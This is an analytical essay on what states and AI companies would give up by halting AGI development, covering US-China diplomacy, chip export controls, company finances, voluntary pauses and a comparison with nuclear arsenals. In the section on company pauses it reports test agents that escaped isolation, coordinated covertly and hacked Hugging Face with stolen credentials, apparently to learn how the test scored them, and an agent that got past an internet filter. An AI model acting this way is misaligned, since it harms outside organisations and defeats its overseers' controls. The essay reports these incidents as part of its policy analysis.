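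The remark about bad elements does not commit the administration to any limit, though the attack on "globalist" regulation did not rule out dealing with Beijing directly. On the day of the speech, China's Foreign Ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the ministry described no specific mechanism. Washington seems to intend to manage the risks itself, and perhaps discuss them with Beijing, without accepting an outside body that has the power to slow American companies down.

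Many American officials also believe that whoever builds AGI first will keep the benefits. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue, so that description is partly out of date. But officials can agree to talk and still believe the race is winner-takes-all, and a government that believes this will expect to give up far more by halting than one that doesn't.

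### What Beijing has said

China's Foreign Ministry answered the September calls for a slowdown twice. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His answer on 15 September, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), was longer and milder. He said that China gives equal weight to development and security and wants to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, and called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI.

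The two answers need to be read together, because the first alone suggests that Beijing dismisses the danger, and the second alone may suggest that it is ready to slow down. The essay that prompted the first answer helps explain it. Amodei had asked for a global slowdown, but he also wanted China to stay behind. He called for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

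President Xi Jinping has been more conciliatory. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, he said that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A state can pursue human control while building ever more capable models. Neither Xi nor the Foreign Ministry endorsed a halt, a cap or pacing in these statements.

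A country that is behind also has a reason not to reject limits altogether, since rules that bind everyone would constrain the leader most. Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, warned in September against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources. His warning reflects China's fear, as the country in second place, that the winner will take everything. That fear makes governance through the United Nations attractive to Beijing, which can hope for support there from developing countries, and makes an agreement that freezes the American lead unattractive.

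Beijing had already shown resistance to limits in its talks with the Biden administration. After Biden and Xi discussed AI near San Francisco in 2023, an American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 hoping to talk about AI's dangers. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was close, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them.

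If Beijing doubts the danger, better evidence or a serious accident could change its mind. If it suspects a trap, more warnings from Americans may only deepen the suspicion, and Washington would have to offer to give up an advantage. Washington is also suspicious of Beijing, and the Los Angeles Times reports that American officials now believe earlier agreements, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cyber security, put American companies at a disadvantage. The newspaper adds that in new talks China could again win concessions by claiming to be behind.

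### Export controls in place of an agreement

A country that leads the race but doesn't trust an agreement can try to slow its rival without one. Export controls require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad, and the United States uses them to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make those chips out of China. With export controls instead of a treaty, the leading country can continue its own development, doesn't need its rival's consent, and can tighten or relax the rules when it likes.

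The controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in another country instead of buying chips. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. Linked data centres count together towards this threshold, and the rule can apply to chips that a data centre has already installed.

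VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, each of which counts as roughly 36,000 units. A Chinese company that rented 300 of them would stay below the limit, at about 10.9 million units. If it rented 200 in each of two linked data centres, it would use about 14.5 million, and the suppliers would need licences. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold also covers a lot of computing unrelated to AGI. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will consider each application separately, so the rule is not an outright ban.

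The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Only the day before, Singapore had signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries on protecting sensitive technology. The controls therefore hurt relations with friendly states as well as sales, which suggests that the wish to hold China back drives American policy.

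Domestic politics affected the timing of the rule. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned that month over an affair with a woman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in Biden's National Security Council, believes the scandal prompted the rule. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributed it to political pressure and rivalry between departments. Their agreement carries some weight because they come from opposite sides, and it gives a Chinese negotiator reason to wonder whether any promise about chips would survive the next scandal in Washington.

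The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The dispute might also affect the first official dialogue on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentioned human control of AI and left out chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted. Beijing was evidently willing to keep the dispute from ruining the talks.

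Supporters of export controls have a serious argument that the controls make a slowdown more likely. Amodei does not want the United States to slow down while China speeds up, and a longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down safely. Washington might also be able to offer to relax the controls in return for inspections or a cap. But the controls also give China a reason to refuse a halt. From Beijing's point of view, a halt that left the chip controls in place would keep China in second place and make it less able to respond if the United States later broke the agreement. Washington would have to choose between keeping the controls as a permanent advantage and offering to relax them as part of a deal, because it could not credibly do both.

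China's AI developers would still be at a disadvantage if the United States relaxed its controls because, as Sheehan points out, they are short of money as well as chips. In May, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Relaxing the controls would therefore be a smaller concession than it sounds, though Americans who regard chips as their main advantage are unlikely to agree.

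### Signs that states might hold back

The best reason to expect restraint is a government's fear of losing control of its own AI systems. A treaty cannot create that fear, which persists even when a rival refuses to stop. The American and Chinese governments both show some signs of it. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Mythos led a US administration that had wanted to race to reconsider talking to Beijing. In Peru in November 2024, the two states also accepted a small restriction, agreeing to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little, since neither had much to gain from handing such decisions to a machine, but they reached the agreement only a few months after the failed Geneva meeting.

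Experts disagree about whether moving more slowly would make states safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as models improve. He forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while making cyber attacks and biological weapons much easier to develop. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. Her argument is a serious objection to a halt that nobody can check, which would prolong the uncertainty. It has less force against a halt with good inspections, and Brundage's fear that competition makes governments and companies careless gives some reason to doubt that a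 fast race would stay open.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an arrangement less demanding for each state, in which leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. They accept that ordinary arms control suits AGI badly, because civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. Companies would have commercial reasons to join the cartel, such as access to valuable markets. A member government could keep the growth and most of the military advantage it expects from AI, but the arrangement would not stop anyone from building AGI.

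Many states outside the race want stronger limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous kinds of AI development, so he had an interest in presenting the week's events as a "groundswell".

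The declaration is weak evidence about what the United States or China would do. Countries without a frontier developer can call for a halt more easily because they have much less to lose from one. But they have some power over the companies. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. If enough large economies did so, frontier developers that ignored the requirements would lose revenue, and the US government would have to weigh that loss against the advantages of racing.

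A few American politicians would go much further than their government. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban any AI with greater intellectual abilities than humans, and would pause work on advanced AI until the country has comprehensive federal rules. Sanders compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where you "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

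The bill shows that at least some legislators in the leading country think the danger outweighs all the listed losses. It is still weak evidence of the country's policy, because its sponsors risked little by introducing it and Trump could veto it. The pause would also be unilateral, since it would end when American regulations were ready, regardless of what China had done. Because the American lead is only six to nine months, Congress would have to write those rules quickly or accept that China might overtake the United States. Making the pause conditional on a matching Chinese law would avoid this risk, but it would also let Beijing block the pause.

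## What a company would give up by stopping

How much a company would lose by stopping depends, as it does for governments, on who else stops. If only one frontier developer stopped training new models, it would keep most of its revenue at first but gradually lose customers as rivals released better models. If every rival stopped too, customers would have no better models to switch to, and the company would mainly lose the growth its investors expect.

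### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, although *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) notes that growth had slowed sharply. These are the company's own figures, but they are more trustworthy than most in the industry because a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus risks legal penalties.

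OpenAI is still private, and its latest revenue figures come from unnamed sources. One source told Reuters in October that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. In September, Axios had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. Unless the sources were measuring different things, at least one of these figures is wrong.

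Developers have also promised to spend enormous sums. Anthropic spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic's filing lists commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, the company's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so covering the total would take more than thirteen years even if it had no other costs. The share sale and a private placement raised about $105 billion for the company, enough for the first year's commitments. To pay for the rest, it has to keep growing. A short pause wouldn't threaten those payments, but a long halt might, unless suppliers released the company from its contracts or it found other uses for the computers.

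Anthropic is close to making money from its current business. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, though the company still made a net loss in the third quarter. If it stopped training, it would save some of its largest costs and might become more profitable for a while. But investors have paid for much more than the current business. At the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has promised to employees.

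Public shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to speed up, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and a separate trust has the right to elect most of the board. Financial pressure is more likely. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC the company would like to borrow in future. It would owe interest on those loans even if it stopped training models. Several investors in the private placement, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, also sell chips to AI developers, so they gain when Anthropic expands.

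### Staff, customers and antitrust law

Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave a company that no longer builds them. Many also own shares, and Anthropic's listing made thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper. A halt that lowered the share price would reduce their wealth and make recruiting harder.

But staff can also leave because a company is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger of AI, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits him with helping to bring such fears into the mainstream. Caution can also attract staff, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become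 more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for a company in the lead. On that view, a company that stopped would lose influence over its rivals as well as sales.

Customers may be slower to leave than AI developers fear. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer writes that he went back to an older Anthropic model in 2026 because he found the newer one less reliable. One customer's experience is weak evidence, but it shows that a higher test score doesn't automatically win business. Price also matters. OpenAI told investors that usage rose after it cut the prices of its cheaper models.

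A joint pause would protect each company from losing customers to the others, but antitrust law makes it risky to arrange. The law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or delay products, because cartels use them to raise prices. Two developers that agreed to postpone their next models could be accused of acting as a cartel, even if safety was their only motive. Either company could lawfully stop alone, but it would lose the most that way. Amodei wants governments to help arrange talks and to grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit. Anyone proposing that companies slow down together therefore needs to explain who would give them permission.

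### What companies have stopped so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No major developer paused. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

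Anthropic had nevertheless promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

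Five months later, an accident showed developers what weak controls could lead to. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the attack in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

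The attack did little economic damage. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He also warned other companies against treating the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Google's cases dated from May, and it disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal made enquiries.

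OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Pretraining is the earlier and usually longer stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| Company and date | What it stopped | How long, and what resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
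| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced; to resume once OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

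The August entries come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed an incident in which an agent got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, while AP linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. *People must remain in control of the future*, a later post signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost" but does not quantify that cost or say how long the pause lasted.

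Companies can therefore stop part of their work without collapsing. But these pauses were short or limited to certain models, and other developers carried on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Anthropic still had new models to offer during its latest pause. It had released two on 9 November, ten days before its listing, and only later announced that it was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

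### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on developers to slow down together. Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly control could fail. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

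Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He wrote on 14 September that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it would otherwise be, even though safety measures had significant costs (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes the post). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down, Common Dreams reports.

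On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. None of these measures slows training by itself, but an auditor might make a later pause easier to check.

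The companies gave more detailed positions on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and how fast development may proceed generally. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. They complained that OpenAI had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

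Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a full stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build AI safely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would accept a pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would address the worry about authoritarian states if inspectors could detect cheating, but it would not address his other two reasons. One is the benefits of AI, which he takes seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and even a pause that everyone obeyed would delay such cures. A supporter of a halt can reply that losing control of AI could end the benefits for good, while a pause would only delay them. The disagreement then depends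 on whether careful companies can keep AI safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks they can, or of how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong.

Some critics think pacing is far too little. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams also quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, who expect regulators to approve dangerous models because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. They call this "safety-washing". Fithian would have companies stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China.

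Others suspect that the rules would mainly protect today's leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches makes the narrower point that a company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars can afford tests, evaluators and waiting periods, while a newcomer would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei's law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups, but it could still discourage the few competitors that leaders have most reason to fear, those trying to catch up.

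Anthropic's lobbying adds to the suspicion. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. It would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it would have overridden some state safety rules. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks the bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wants. He suggests testing this by writing the strong bill the essay describes. His suspicion would look much weaker if Anthropic supported it.

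### Testing a promise to slow down

When a company announces that it is slowing down, it helps to ask whether it is giving anything up, whether outsiders can check the promise, and whether the promise depends on what rivals do. A promise to give up nothing is weak evidence of a company's priorities, and rivals can't rely on a promise they can't check. In a stag hunt, where each company prefers to stop if the others do, a company can sensibly make its promise conditional on the others stopping, provided that everyone can tell when they have. But if the condition will never be met, the company will never have to stop.

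Anthropic probably gives something up by delaying, because the delay holds back a future product. Before the listing, it told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The delay also doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it is hard to check, because outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the postponed work, and Anthropic decides when the model is safe enough to train. Tech Trenches makes this criticism but also notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Its author believes that the company did postpone something, since lying in the prospectus would have been legally dangerous. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish what they found.

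Altman and Brockman's post contains a much larger promise, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI gives up nothing today by making this promise, though keeping it could one day cost the company most of its expected value. Nobody can check the promise yet, because the post gives no threshold at which OpenAI would have to stop. The promise does not formally depend on rivals making it too, though OpenAI asks them all to do so. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a product and anyone could see that the model had not been released.

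Comparing Anthropic's six weeks with the length of a typical lead gives a rough idea of what a company might give up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. If a company with a typical lead released its next model six weeks late, it would have about one week of that lead left.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Competition with other American companies therefore explains a developer's reluctance to wait six weeks better than competition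 with China does. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would give up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before.

Epoch measured how long models stay on top, while Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, months before any release, so the comparison with Epoch's median doesn't show that Anthropic gave up 86 percent of a lead. Anthropic might make up the time later or extend the delay. Some leads last much longer than seven weeks, and nobody knows whether the postponed model would have led. OpenAI had also paused some of its own work, which may have reduced what Anthropic gave up.

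The comparison also doesn't show how much money the lost time would cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise was a response to Amodei's essay. The seven-week figure doesn't measure the benefit of the delay either, which depends on whether six weeks is long enough to protect the model from theft and make it behave as Anthropic intends.

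## Comparing the value of controlling AGI with the value of a nuclear arsenal

The United States and the Soviet Union also thought they had a lot to lose by limiting their nuclear weapons, and they still signed agreements to do so. How strong a precedent this is for AGI depends on what each side gave up. An arsenal and an AGI produce value in different ways, so the losses from limiting them would also differ.

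| | Nuclear arsenal | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it earn money? | No, it costs taxpayers money every year | Probably, since weaker models already do |
| Does its value come from use? | No, mainly from deterring war without use | Yes, mainly |
| Does more of it keep adding value? | Very little, once enough would survive an attack | Probably, at an uncertain rate |
| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
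| Can its civilian and military forms be separated? | Partly | Hardly |

A government saves money by giving up warheads, but if it halts AGI development, it loses future tax revenue and reduces the value of companies it doesn't own. The owners of those companies can sue, lobby and fund election campaigns.

A nuclear missile can deter attacks for thirty years without leaving its silo, so a limit on missiles changes nothing in most people's daily lives. An AI model, by contrast, earns money only if people use it. A halt on training would leave existing models in use, so the only loss would be the benefits that better models would have added.

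Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. By contrast, most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and bombs usually need about 90 percent, although the same centrifuges can produce both.

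Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control for AI is a category error and that the United States should instead deny China the chips and machines it needs. Their argument is strong against a treaty that bans military AI and leaves civilian AI alone, but weaker against a limit on all large training runs, whatever their purpose. They say computing time can't be inspected or capped, yet their policy requires governments to know where the chips are.

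### Why extra warheads add so little

A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its warheads would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. Beyond that point, additional warheads would mostly hit targets that others had already destroyed. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, gives the Pentagon's estimate that the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads would have destroyed about 76 percent of Soviet industry. Doubling the force to 800 would have raised that to about 77 percent, although it would have killed many more people.

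McNamara argued in 1964 that 400 megatons would soon be enough. The United States then had almost 17,000, more than forty times as much, according to *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998). That year it also stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons because it had a huge surplus. It could easily do this without waiting for a treaty, since more uranium was worth almost nothing to it.

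Extra warheads can still matter if a rival learns to destroy missiles in their silos or shoot them down in flight, because they replace the ones that would be lost. But a state can often deal with that threat more cheaply by hiding its weapons, for instance in submarines.

Governments kept building nuclear weapons even when extra ones brought little benefit. The American stockpile grew from two weapons in 1945 to more than 32,000, according to NTI. Schwartz attributes part of the growth to competition between the armed services, because the Army wanted a share of the money going to the Air Force. Weapons can therefore have a lobby without having paying customers. Part of the growth came from a mistake. In 1974 the defence secretary asked for forces able to destroy 70 percent of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war. His staff read this as 70 percent of every factory,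 which created a requirement for perhaps several thousand extra weapons.

AGI has no obvious point at which more becomes useless. Ten thousand copies of a system that can do research could work on ten thousand problems, and a more capable version could attempt problems the earlier one couldn't solve. Returns would still diminish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical study of pauses in AI development, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. Returns diminish much faster in the Pentagon's estimates, where doubling the force added almost nothing. Running medical trials and building factories and power stations also take time, which extra intelligence may not shorten much. Accepting a limit that leaves today's AI in place would therefore mean giving up more than accepting a limit on surplus warheads, but nobody knows how much more.

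### What the two have cost

The fullest account of American nuclear spending is Brookings' *Atomic Audit*, edited by Schwartz, which covers bombs, missiles, aircraft, submarines, command systems, defences and waste. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998) puts the total at $5,481.1 billion in 1996 dollars, or $5,821.0 billion including the expected cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up. That was roughly 29 percent of all American military spending in the period, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology.

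Schwartz says the total is a minimum, because the government never tracked all the costs. The largest uncertainty is how much of the budget for ordinary forces went to nuclear roles. The study assumes 15 percent, or $1.2 trillion, and a 20 percent share would add $400 billion. The explosives themselves were relatively cheap, while launching, targeting, controlling and defending against nuclear weapons accounted for 86 percent of the spending.

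The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that the current arsenal will cost $946 billion over ten years. This includes $129 billion for likely overruns, but excludes the clean-up of old production sites and a large recent increase in the cost of the new Sentinel missile.

The AI figure, by contrast, measures capital spending, or capex, which is what companies pay for buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as they stood at the end of October, and gets $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

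| | Total | Average per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons, 1940–1996 | $5.48 trillion (1996 dollars) | $98 billion | Past government spending, at a minimum |
| US nuclear forces, 2025–2034 | $946 billion (not adjusted for inflation) | $95 billion | Planned government spending, with overruns |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion | Planned private spending on buildings and equipment |

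In one year, the four companies plan to spend more than three quarters of what the United States expects to spend on nuclear forces over ten years. American prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the Cold War programme cost about $200 billion a year in today's money. The companies plan to spend more than three times that.

Not all of this money is for AI, and very little is for AGI in particular. Amazon also builds warehouses, and most AI data centres serve customers as well as train models. But the figure leaves out China and some large American investors, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Adding the AI developers' own commitments would count some spending twice, because developers such as Anthropic rent computers from the companies already counted.

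None of these figures measures what the arsenal or AGI is worth. Nuclear weapons were worth far more than $5.5 trillion if they prevented a third world war, but had negative value if they only made one more likely. Brookings notes that as early as 1950 American officials considered them cheap for what they provided, but never checked whether this was true.

Private spending is slightly better evidence, because investors lose their own money if they are wrong. But it shows only what they expect, and competition can push it above what the result is worth. In *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria says that the four companies see AI compute as a market where the winner takes all or most, and that "none of them is willing to lose". If four companies each spend $180 billion to win a market worth $400 billion, the winner gains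 $220 billion, but the four together lose $320 billion.

In the first nine months of 2026, these four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). So the companies had to pay dividends out of reserves, borrowing or share sales.

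### How much AGI might be worth

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one of the largest estimates of AGI's value. He supposes that AGI could give everyone on Earth the living standard of a comfortable person in a rich country, which would raise the world's yearly output from about $76 trillion to $750 trillion. The calculation counts later income for less than income today, using a discount rate of 5 percent a year. The extra $674 trillion a year, continuing forever, then has a present value of $674 trillion / 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion.

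This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A discount rate of 10 percent would halve it. If the extra income arrived all at once but only after twenty years, it would be worth about $5,100 trillion today. The estimate measures the value to all of humanity, and no company or country would receive all of it.

By Russell's figure, postponing the whole income stream by one year would cost about $640 trillion, several times the world's current yearly output. But a larger prize also makes it more important not to lose it altogether. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 80 percent to more than 84 percent, because 0.84 is 5 percent more than 0.80, enough to offset the loss from waiting. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a supporter of racing who cites an enormous value for AGI still has to show that delay wouldn't make it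 much safer.

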